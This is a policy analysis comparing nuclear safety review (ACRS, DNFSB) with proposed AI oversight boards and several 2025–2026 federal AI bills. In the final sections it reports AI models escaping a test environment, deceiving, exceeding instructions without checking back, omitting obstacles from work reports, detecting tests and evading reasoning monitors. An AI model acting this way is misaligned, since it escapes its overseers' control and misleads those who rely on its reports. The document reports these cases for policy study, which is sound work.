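The EU's exception for "strategic interests of the Union" is too broad to copy, because an official could apply it to almost any report that embarrassed a European company or complicated a trade negotiation.

Experts may be less frank in public, a concern the AEC raised about the ACRS in 1957. Redaction doesn't address it, and the usual remedy is to publish the conclusions but let members argue over the draft in private.

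### When to publish and whether the company comments first

The ACRS publishes its letter before the NRC votes on a license, so the commissioners and the public can read the same advice before the decision. An AI company can release a model without waiting for anyone, so a board that takes too long will publish after the company has decided. But publishing early can reveal an unannounced product to competitors and, if the company is publicly traded, move its share price. Board members and staff would need a ban on trading shares in AI companies. A reasonable compromise is to send the finding to the company at once and publish it by the day of release, so that customers can read it before they decide whether to use the model.

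Letting the company comment on a draft before publication helps the board avoid mistakes. Reviewers may misread a log, and one wrong number in a published report would give the company an easy way to dismiss the rest. The EU regulation has no step at which a company comments on a panel opinion. The Energy Department may have persuaded the DNFSB to drop part of Recommendation 2020-1, and outsiders can tell only because the DNFSB published the letters. If a company's comments stay private, the public cannot tell whether the board corrected a mistake or dropped a finding under pressure.

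### A specimen clause

This clause could go into a state or federal bill for an advisory board on frontier AI. It depends on other sections to define its terms and give the board a right to information.

> (a) The Board must publish each finding and recommendation within 30 days of adopting it or on the day the developer releases the model concerned, whichever comes first. It needs no one else's consent. (b) Before publishing, the Board must give the developer 10 days, or fewer if the release is nearer, to correct errors of fact and propose redactions. It must publish the developer's comments with the final text, subject to (c). (c) The Board may redact only classified information, trade secrets and details that would materially help someone cause serious harm. It must mark and explain each redaction and restore the text once the reason no longer applies. It may not redact the existence or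 seriousness of a finding or the name of anyone who must reply. (d) Each recommendation must name the developer or official who must reply. Within 30 days of publication, the recipient must accept or reject each part in writing, with reasons, and set a date for completing whatever it accepts. The Board must publish the reply, subject to (c). (e) A developer that misses the reply deadline must pay $100,000 for each day until it replies. An official who misses it must explain the delay in person to the responsible legislative committee within 14 days. (f) If the Board lacks a quorum, its executive director must perform its duties under this section for staff findings and recommendations, and recipients must reply to them.

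Paragraph (a) gives the board both the power and the duty to publish. If publishing were optional, members could agree to withhold a report in exchange for a company's cooperation, and officials could press them to withhold one. The paragraph's last sentence prevents a repeat of 1956, when the Atomic Energy Commission withheld a report on the Fermi reactor by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

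The comment period in (b) is a third as long as the DNFSB's because AI companies work to shorter schedules. The developer can't extend it by asking for more time, the way the Energy Department did with Recommendation 2020-1.

Under (c), the company proposes redactions and the board decides on them. Many companies will want a right to challenge the board's decision in court, and a legislature may have to grant one for trade secrets. The court should then rule only on the disputed words, while the board publishes the rest on time. The board can't override the government's classification of a document, but it must still disclose that a finding exists, which makes it harder to suppress a finding by classifying it.

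Paragraph (d) requires the recipient to answer each part separately, so a company can't accept a recommendation in general and ignore the expensive parts. It also requires a completion date, because the Energy Department has accepted recommendations and then taken years to carry them out. Thirty days is far too long if a model has escaped onto other people's computers, so the oversight body needs a separate power for emergencies. Companies may object that a compulsory public reply violates the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A duty to state what the company will do about a specific safety finding is narrower and probably easier to defend, but a drafter should not ask for the company's general opinions.

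The penalty in (e) applies only to silence, so a company that rejects every recommendation on time pays nothing. Ten days of silence would cost $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53. That would matter to a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, but one with $50 billion could ignore it for months, so a legislature might prefer a percentage of revenue. Fining an official is less practical, but a public appearance at least lets legislators ask why the reply is late.

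Without paragraph (f), a president or governor could end the duty to respond by leaving seats empty, which is roughly what has happened at the DNFSB. Some lawyers will object that staff who weren't appointed by an elected official shouldn't be able to impose duties on a company. Paragraph (f) limits that problem by requiring only a written answer to the staff's recommendations.

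## Deciding who may block a release: the federal drafts

A company that must respond to a board's findings can still reject them all and release its model. Five federal drafts from 2025 and 2026 address what happens when a reviewer finds a model unsafe. Two are bills in Congress whose full texts are available. Two others, a plan under negotiation in the Senate and a bill drafted by Anthropic, are known only from press accounts. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the fifth on December 4, 2026. None has become law, and any pending bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

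### Licensing and blocking

A licensing rule forbids release until the government approves it, whereas a blocking rule permits release unless the government stops it in time. The Food and Drug Administration uses both. A company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, but it can begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency orders a hold. Reactors need a license, so the ACRS advises the NRC while the application is still pending.

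Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron on March 1, gives it to a federal agency for a 30-day review, and plans to release it on March 31.

| What the agency does | Licensing rule | Blocking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no danger on March 21 | Approves Heron, which can go on sale at once | Heron goes on sale on March 31, or sooner if the agency waives the remaining days |
| Finds a serious danger on March 21 | Refuses approval | Must issue an order by March 31 and be ready to defend it |
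| Has only unclear results on March 31 | Heron stays off the market | Heron goes on sale unless the agency can justify an order |
| Finishes late, on April 15, and finds no danger | The company has lost 15 days | The company has lost nothing |
| Finishes late, on April 15, and finds a serious danger | Heron has never been on sale | The public has had Heron for 15 days |

In the last case, the agency might still be able to order Heron withdrawn. If Heron runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off but can't undo what people have already done with it. If the company has published Heron's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A drafter could therefore require approval before a company releases weights and use a blocking rule for models that stay on its servers.

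How much the choice matters depends on how often the agency is late and how bad a dangerous release would be. Suppose the agency reviews 100 models, finishes 20 of them 15 days late, and five of the 100 are dangerous. If lateness is unrelated to danger, one of the late models will be dangerous and 19 will be harmless. A licensing rule would delay the harmless ones by 285 days in total, while a blocking rule would allow one dangerous model on the market for 15 days. Someone might accept those 15 days if they expected the model to cause a wave of fraud, but not if they expected it to help start an epidemic. Alarming results take longer to check, so dangerous models are probably more likely to be reviewed late, which favors licensing.

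Under a licensing rule, the agency has little reason to hurry, because it can expect more blame for approving a dangerous model than for holding up a good one for a month. Under a blocking rule, a company gains by handing over its documents late, since that leaves the agency less of the 30 days to review them. The 30 days should therefore start only when the agency has everything it needs to begin.

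The consequence of a missed deadline matters more than whether a law is called a licensing law or a blocking law. A licensing law works like a blocking law if a release counts as approved when the agency doesn't respond in time. If the agency can restart the 30-day period whenever it likes, even a blocking law works like a licensing law, because the company can never count on a release date.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

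The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, resembles a licensing law but does not require the government to approve a model before release. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the Secretary of Energy needed for the program, including code, training data and model weights. No one could deploy such a model without meeting these requirements, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

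The bill sets no pass mark. The Secretary could stop a company only if it refused to take part. A developer that took part would get a formal report on the risks the department found, and could then release the model. If the department found on March 21 that Heron could help someone build a biological weapon, the company could legally put it on sale the next day.

The bill doesn't define "participate" or set a deadline for the tests. If participating means completing them, a slow department could hold up a release indefinitely. If it means handing over the materials, Heron could go on sale before anyone had tested it. The bill provides no appeal of its own, so a company would have to rely on general administrative law to challenge the department. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban on deployment would not cover internal use.

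The bill's purpose, to collect evidence for Congress, helps explain these gaps. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment, and the testing program would end after seven years. The bill therefore leaves a later Congress to decide who may block a release.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different bill.

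### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) contains the most detailed blocking rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, after circulating their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft.

The bill relies on private testers. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the company and the department simultaneously, at least every six months. It would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A verifier could therefore accept considerable danger in a model that promised new medicines.

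If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. Unlike the verifier, the Secretary would not have to weigh the model's benefits. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, however small.

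The bill doesn't require a government review before release. A company must publish a report on a new model by the day it goes on sale, so the department might not hear of the model before then. Suppose Heron went on sale on March 31 and the company's verifier identified an imminent catastrophic risk on April 15. The verifier would have to notify the Secretary by April 18. If the Secretary issued a provisional order that day, it would take effect as soon as the company received it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent.

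The company would have until April 28 to request a hearing. If it waited until then, the Secretary would have until May 28 to hold the hearing and reach a decision. The provisional order would lapse on June 2 at the latest, 45 days after the company received it, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed both dates, the company could put Heron back on sale. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, because the bill requires a provisional one to be in force, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. The 45-day limit protects companies from an open-ended suspension, but a slow department could lose a strong case.

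A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding based on current facts. The company can ask for the order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary must support the order with "adequate evidence," which the bill doesn't define. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn an order that is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether they would have decided the same way. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts cannot review a provisional order on its own, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales with only a hearing inside the department that issued the order.

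Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could also go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would generally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the company could not avoid an order by retraining Heron slightly and renaming it.

The trigger is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers an imminent risk of harm that may be years away. If Heron could help someone prepare an attack over the next two years, the Secretary could argue that the risk already existed. A company would reply that this reading makes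 the word "imminent" meaningless. A drafter should specify the intended reading, because the two would lead to very different numbers of orders.

The Secretary of Commerce doesn't have to act on a verifier's referral or answer it. The bill lets state attorneys general sign up to receive referrals, and provisional orders go to Congress, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish either. The Secretary of Energy has a duty to answer the DNFSB, and the bill could give the Secretary of Commerce a similar duty to answer verifiers, with a deadline of a few days. The Secretary would then have to explain in writing why a model that a licensed verifier considered an imminent danger was still on sale.

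LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to work on the bill in September and add language on containing models. But Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

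### The Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block AI models it judged unsafe and place companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen (2026) reported the terms on September 11 in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, citing Senate aides, a lobbyist and another source familiar with the talks. Companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and they could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court.

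Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps. This would put part of the burden on the developer, which would have to produce evidence. The reported terms do not specify whether weak evidence would be enough to block a release or whether the government would still have to prove that the model was dangerous.

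Which side has the burden of proof would often decide the case. For example, the UK institute's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview narrowed its true success rate only to between about 7% and 65%. If the legal threshold were 50%, a government that had to prove the rate was above it would lose, and so would a company that had to prove the rate was not.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not settled who would run the tests and that nobody had published the bill's text. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell, whose own framework would make testing compulsory, wanted the national laboratories involved. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that there were disputes over how far the bill should go.

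The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before the government could stop a model. The company gave the draft to lawmakers in confidence, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes it based on a Politico report. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found a qualifying danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to notify the department. Officials there could then go to federal court for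 an order halting the release or use of the model.

The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds, but its list includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the reported version of Anthropic's list omits.

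The reporting periods also start at different times. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that discovered a danger on the fifth day of a 30-day assessment could apparently wait until the 33rd day to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier determines that the danger exists, even if the assessment is unfinished.

Asking a judge first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But judges have no staff who can test a model, and they may hesitate to shut down a major product when the two sides' experts disagree about what the evidence shows. The Commerce Department would presumably carry the burden of proof because it would be asking for the order. The reported terms don't include a deadline for the judge, a sponsor in Congress or a penalty, though a company that defied the judge's order could be held in contempt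 of court.

### The AI Threat Prevention Act

The Future of Life Institute's AI Threat Prevention Act comes closest to a licensing rule. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Testing before use matters for a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI had not yet released the model.

A bill can require developers to test a system without requiring the system to pass, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill shows. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the 2026 act doesn't specify the pass mark, the official who would apply it or the penalty for ignoring it. The institute was clearer in 2024, when it recommended that the most advanced general-purpose systems need a license, that developers have to prove a system suitable for release, and that auditors be able to prohibit a release. The 2026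 act may not follow all of those recommendations. It is an advocacy group's proposal, and the summary names no sponsor in Congress.

### The five drafts compared

| | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft | AI Threat Prevention Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Bill text | Bill text | Press accounts only | Press accounts only | Institute's summary |
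| Who tests | Energy Department | Private verifiers hired by the company | In dispute | Private evaluators, whom companies may pay | Independent testers |
| Who decides | The company, once it has taken part | Secretary of Commerce | The government; no official named | A federal judge | Not in the summary |
| Legal standard | Participation, whatever the result | Imminent catastrophic risk | "Unsafe", not yet defined | Foreseeable, imminent risk of listed harms | Not in the summary |
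| Burden of proof | Not addressed | Secretary | Unsettled | Presumably Commerce Department | Not in the summary |
| Deadline | None for the tests | Provisional orders last up to 45 days; final orders 90, renewable | None reported | 72 hours for evaluators to report | Not in the summary |
| Appeal | None of its own | Department hearing, then federal court | Federal court | None reported beyond the courts | Not in the summary |
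| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; prison for willful violations | None reported | None reported | Not in the summary |

### Binding standards or a narrow trigger

A coalition of 20 organizations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate on September 16 for mandatory, enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. It also wanted independent evaluations before companies deployed models internally or released them to the public. The coalition included groups outside AI safety, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies.

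The letter doesn't ask for a license or any particular power to block. A binding standard could work with either rule, or with fines after a release. Such a standard would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary stop an imminent catastrophe but leaves lesser failures mostly to the verifier's recommendations. A company has 14 days to describe its planned response to these recommendations, and later regulations would specify when it must make the corrections.

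OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including mandatory independent audits. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announced this at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called it the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessments. Supporting audits doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting the emergency orders, which would burden it far more if the Secretary used them.

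Anthropic objected to SB 1047 partly because it gave officials wide discretion and allowed court orders before any harm had occurred. Those objections may explain why Anthropic wants a narrow trigger. Its new draft would allow such orders, but only for a few grave dangers. A company could plan for a short list of dangers more easily than for a general duty to be safe, and officials would find it harder to use the law against a company they disliked.

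Critics have called the draft autocratic and said it lets technology companies set an acceptable number of deaths, Tech Times UK reports. The criticism about deaths applies equally to the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, which use the same threshold of 50 people. A law that lets the government stop a product needs some threshold, and this one is based on expected harm, so the government would not have to wait for 50 deaths. A better criticism is that the draft could leave the government unable to act against serious dangers outside the list, such as a model expected to kill 40 people or to help build a chemical weapon. Its evaluators would also depend on the industry for their income. These problems would matter less if a separate law set binding standards for ordinary risks and the draft's narrow trigger were kept for emergencies.

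### Delay, political misuse and free speech

Speaker Johnson argued in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. President Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Thune nevertheless thought the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. The concern about delay is strongest against a licensing rule without a deadline and much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would delay nobody until the Secretary issued an order.

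The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure, so the president could press the secretary to issue an order against a rival's company, or to issue none at all. In 2026 the administration was reportedly already choosing which companies could use new models, without any such statute. To prevent misuse, the FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, notice to Congress and publication of final orders. It would also forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would let companies sue over any attempt. But the ban might not cover pressure that officials justified on other grounds, such as trade.

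None of these safeguards helps if the Secretary refuses to act. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints and must consult but can overrule. A blocking rule depends on one official's willingness to use it, and a president who considers the danger a hoax is unlikely to choose a Secretary eager to use it. Under a licensing rule, models would stay off the market if the official did nothing, which would give companies a strong reason to complain publicly. That may be the best political argument for licensing, although a hostile official could exploit the same rule by quietly leaving an application undecided.

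Courts might also treat a limit on release as a limit on speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still classify limits on open release or on access through a company's servers as an administrative prior restraint, in which officials restrict speech before it reaches the public. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system and held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and obtain a prompt decision from a court.

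If courts applied those requirements to AI, a licensing law that put the burden on developers and set no deadline would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Anthropic's procedure would be the easiest to defend because a judge decides first. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but its provisional orders would be clearly open to challenge because they can last up to 45 days without ordinary court review. A drafter could reduce that risk by letting the company go to court as soon as it received a provisional order, while keeping the order in force until the judge ruled.

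### The override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate plan and Anthropic's draft would all override some state laws, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such clause. The coalition asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar objection to the earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft. Branch complained that Congress was proposing "to take those tools away" from states and rely on federal safeguards that did not yet exist, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*.

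Supporters of a single federal law can reply that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so 50 separate decisions about release would be unworkable. This is a good argument for giving one official the power to block a release. It is less persuasive against state requirements for audits or incident reports, since a company can send the same document to several governments.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no end date, unlike the three-year suspension in the earlier draft, but it covers narrower subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Because the ban covers only "new" obligations, laws already in force, such as SB 53, would arguably survive. AB 1's embedded evaluators would almost certainly not survive, but its emergency orders might in part,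 because orders to contain an incident don't clearly fall under any of the three subjects.

The bill's timing strengthens Branch's objection. The ban on state rules has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply from the day the bill became law. But large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and they would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. In the meantime, a state might be unable to require audits, even though no federal law yet required them. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

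## Whether reactor practice carries over to AI, tested on one model release

None of the federal drafts is law, so a committee that reviewed AI models today would have no licensing agency to advise. Critics of the nuclear comparison can cite this and at least four other differences between reactors and AI models.

### Advice with no license behind it

Critics can object that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gets its influence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose license every reactor company needs, and that an AI committee would have no comparable agency to give it influence.

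The objection is right that a committee with no licensing agency behind it needs its own legal right to information, which the ACRS never had. But a committee can influence decisions that don't involve a license, such as an AI company's decision to release each model. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) works without licenses, relying on the Secretary of Energy's duty to reply. A statute could put the same duty on an AI company's chief executive.

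Creating a license would not be enough to reproduce the NRC's system. Stein points out that the NRC has no authority to withhold a license from a reactor that meets its stated requirements. Applicants therefore know what they must prove, and the ACRS can ask whether they have proved it. AI has no comparable requirements, so a new licensing agency would have to rely on its own judgment in the early cases. An expert committee would probably be most useful during that period, as the ACRS was when reactor rules were new.

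### Core damage frequency and the missing number for AI

Reactor reviewers can compare a plant's estimated risk with an agreed figure. Core damage frequency is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat enough to be seriously damaged. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000, so a hundred reactors that just met it would have about one such accident per century. The benchmark supports safety goals from 1986, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer.

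Engineers calculate the frequency of accidents from sequences of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Its backup generators fail in one such case out of 1,000, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. The frequency for this sequence is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one accident in 200,000 years. Engineers add the frequencies of all the sequences to get the figure for the plant. They have decades of records on how often generators fail, but the estimate can be far too low if they overlook a shared cause, such as a flood that disables every generator at once.

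Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. It also explains where each falls short. The results don't yield a yearly probability of disaster, partly because a model, unlike a generator, may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

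AI companies and legislators use numbers mostly to describe the size of a harm. OpenAI's framework for complying with AI laws has thresholds for deaths and damage much like those in SB 53, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A reviewer can't use those thresholds to determine how likely a disaster has to be before the company should hold a model back.

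The history of reactor review suggests that a committee can be useful without a numerical estimate of risk. The ACRS had been reviewing reactors by law for 18 years when the government published its first major study of accident probabilities, the Rasmussen Report, in 1975. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the report correctly identified the type of risk that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. But the NRC withdrew its approval of the executive summary, which had said that reactor accidents were less likely and less serious than fires or plane crashes. Federal auditors later warned the NRC against basing its decisions mainly on such estimates.

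An AI committee without an agreed figure for acceptable risk could still show that a particular danger exists. It would have more trouble deciding that a model was safe enough, because its members might each use a different threshold. A drafter should therefore ask the committee for specific findings and leave the overall decision to whoever is accountable for the release.

The committee could examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that AI researchers justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which doesn't show that it works for AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning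 (training by reward). The company treats full safety cases as a distant aim because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable. Even an incomplete safety case would let a committee challenge the developer's claims individually.

### Private companies and the Constitution

The DNFSB inspects government-owned sites. A private AI company could object that evaluators in its offices would learn its trade secrets and that their visits were searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it listed only four, including mining and firearms dealing. AI development probably doesn't qualify yet.

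These cases affect how a state enforces an inspection more than whether it can conduct one. Safety inspectors can get a warrant under a general inspection plan, without suspecting a crime. A statute could also let the company object to a judge before it faces a penalty for refusing, as long as the judge must rule within days.

Trade secrets are a more familiar problem, because the ACRS already discusses private companies' secrets in closed session. Since November, four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have also been assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The program shows that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer, but because OpenAI chose the groups, it doesn't show that the developer would accept a reviewer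 it disliked. Government ownership doesn't guarantee access either, as the DNFSB found in 2026.

### A product that changes every few weeks

By the time the ACRS reviews a reactor, the company has settled most of the design. OpenAI issued four system cards in 11 weeks, about as long as the ACRS took on average to write one letter on a combined license. The first, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated September 3. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers updates to two related models, followed on October 7. OpenAI then published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and a card for the next Astra model on November 17.

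Reactors also change after approval, and since 1962 the committee has not had to review every license amendment. An AI board could skip minor updates too, but it would have trouble identifying them. Engineers can usually work out which parts of a plant a new valve will affect, but nobody can reliably predict which of a model's behaviors will change with a little more training. A better rule would require the developer to run the same tests on every version and notify the board if any result worsened by more than a set amount.

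The DNFSB's resident inspectors are a better precedent here than the ACRS's design review, because they follow ongoing work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A reviewer who arrives just before release has missed the first two stages, and OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during the research stage.

### Finding reviewers who don't need the industry

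Few people can judge a frontier model. Many of them learned how at a frontier developer or work for a small testing organization that needs developers' permission to see new models. A skeptic could conclude that an AI board can't find members who both understand the models and are independent.

The nuclear bodies have the same problem and haven't solved it. The ACRS shows that part-time service lets experts keep another job, but its pay is unlikely to attract many senior AI researchers. Some might serve anyway, for the influence or because they are worried about the technology.

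The prospect of future work for a developer probably threatens a reviewer's independence more than a past job does, which is another reason to pay members from public money or a compulsory fee. A board would lose too many candidates if it excluded everyone who had ever tested models for a developer. Members could instead stay out of any review of a company that had paid them or their employer in the previous two years. Universities can also train new reviewers on open-weight models without a developer's consent.

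### Whether reviewers made nuclear power expensive

Opponents of an AI board can argue that regulation raised the cost of nuclear power and slowed construction, and would do the same to AI. The history partly supports them. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A court ruling in the early 1970s required an environmental analysis for every licensing decision, which added about two years to pending cases. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980 and tightened its requirements. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first unit received its operating license six years after its construction permit, while the second, which got its permit in 1974, took 13 years.

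Little of this evidence suggests that the reviewing bodies caused the delays. The ACRS was already reviewing every power reactor in 1966, when permits took 13 months, so its existence can't explain why they took nearly three times as long four years later. During the 1960s, the number of license applications and inspections grew sixfold, while the staff grew by only half. Opponents mounted major challenges in one hearing in 1966 and in nine in 1970. The DNFSB is even less likely to have caused the delays, because Congress created it in 1988 and it doesn't review commercial plants.

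There is little sign that the ACRS caused more recent delays either. Its reviews took about 3% to 11% of licensing time. Stein finds that since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules from their staff, compared with their own standard of 18 to 60 days. A drafter who wants a fast system therefore has at least as much reason to worry about the officials who decide as about the experts who advise them.

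The committee may still have added to construction costs indirectly by pressing for safety measures that later became requirements. Companies keep paying for a stronger building long after the review ends, so review times don't capture this cost. The committee's share is hard to estimate because the NRC might have imposed many of the same requirements without its advice. Regulation after 1979 also can't fully explain the industry's decline, because utilities had placed no new orders since 1978.

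The utilities' complaints about inspectors are more relevant to AI. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that NRC inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of surveyed plant employees described retribution for refusing. Several utilities had paid for the study, which is a reason for caution. But a year later the NRC's inspector general found that inspectors were unclear about how to focus on the most important safety issues. An embedded evaluator could apply the same informal pressure. The statute could require evaluators to put each demand in writing and cite the rule behind it.

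### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Fifty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

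OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a product it had expected to sell. But outsiders can't tell from Jain's phrase where the bar was or how far the model fell short. OpenAI also set the bar itself and could lower it as well as raise it, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will continue to "evolve" its older safety framework.

The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra give this worry some support. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release. According to the summary of its main findings in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

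OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was less candid in one respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. That doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, because GPT-6.2 Astra could still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. An outside reviewer would have wanted the results for all three models side by side.

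SecureBio's work shows how much outside reviewers can do in that time. The group, which tests AI models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models will help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

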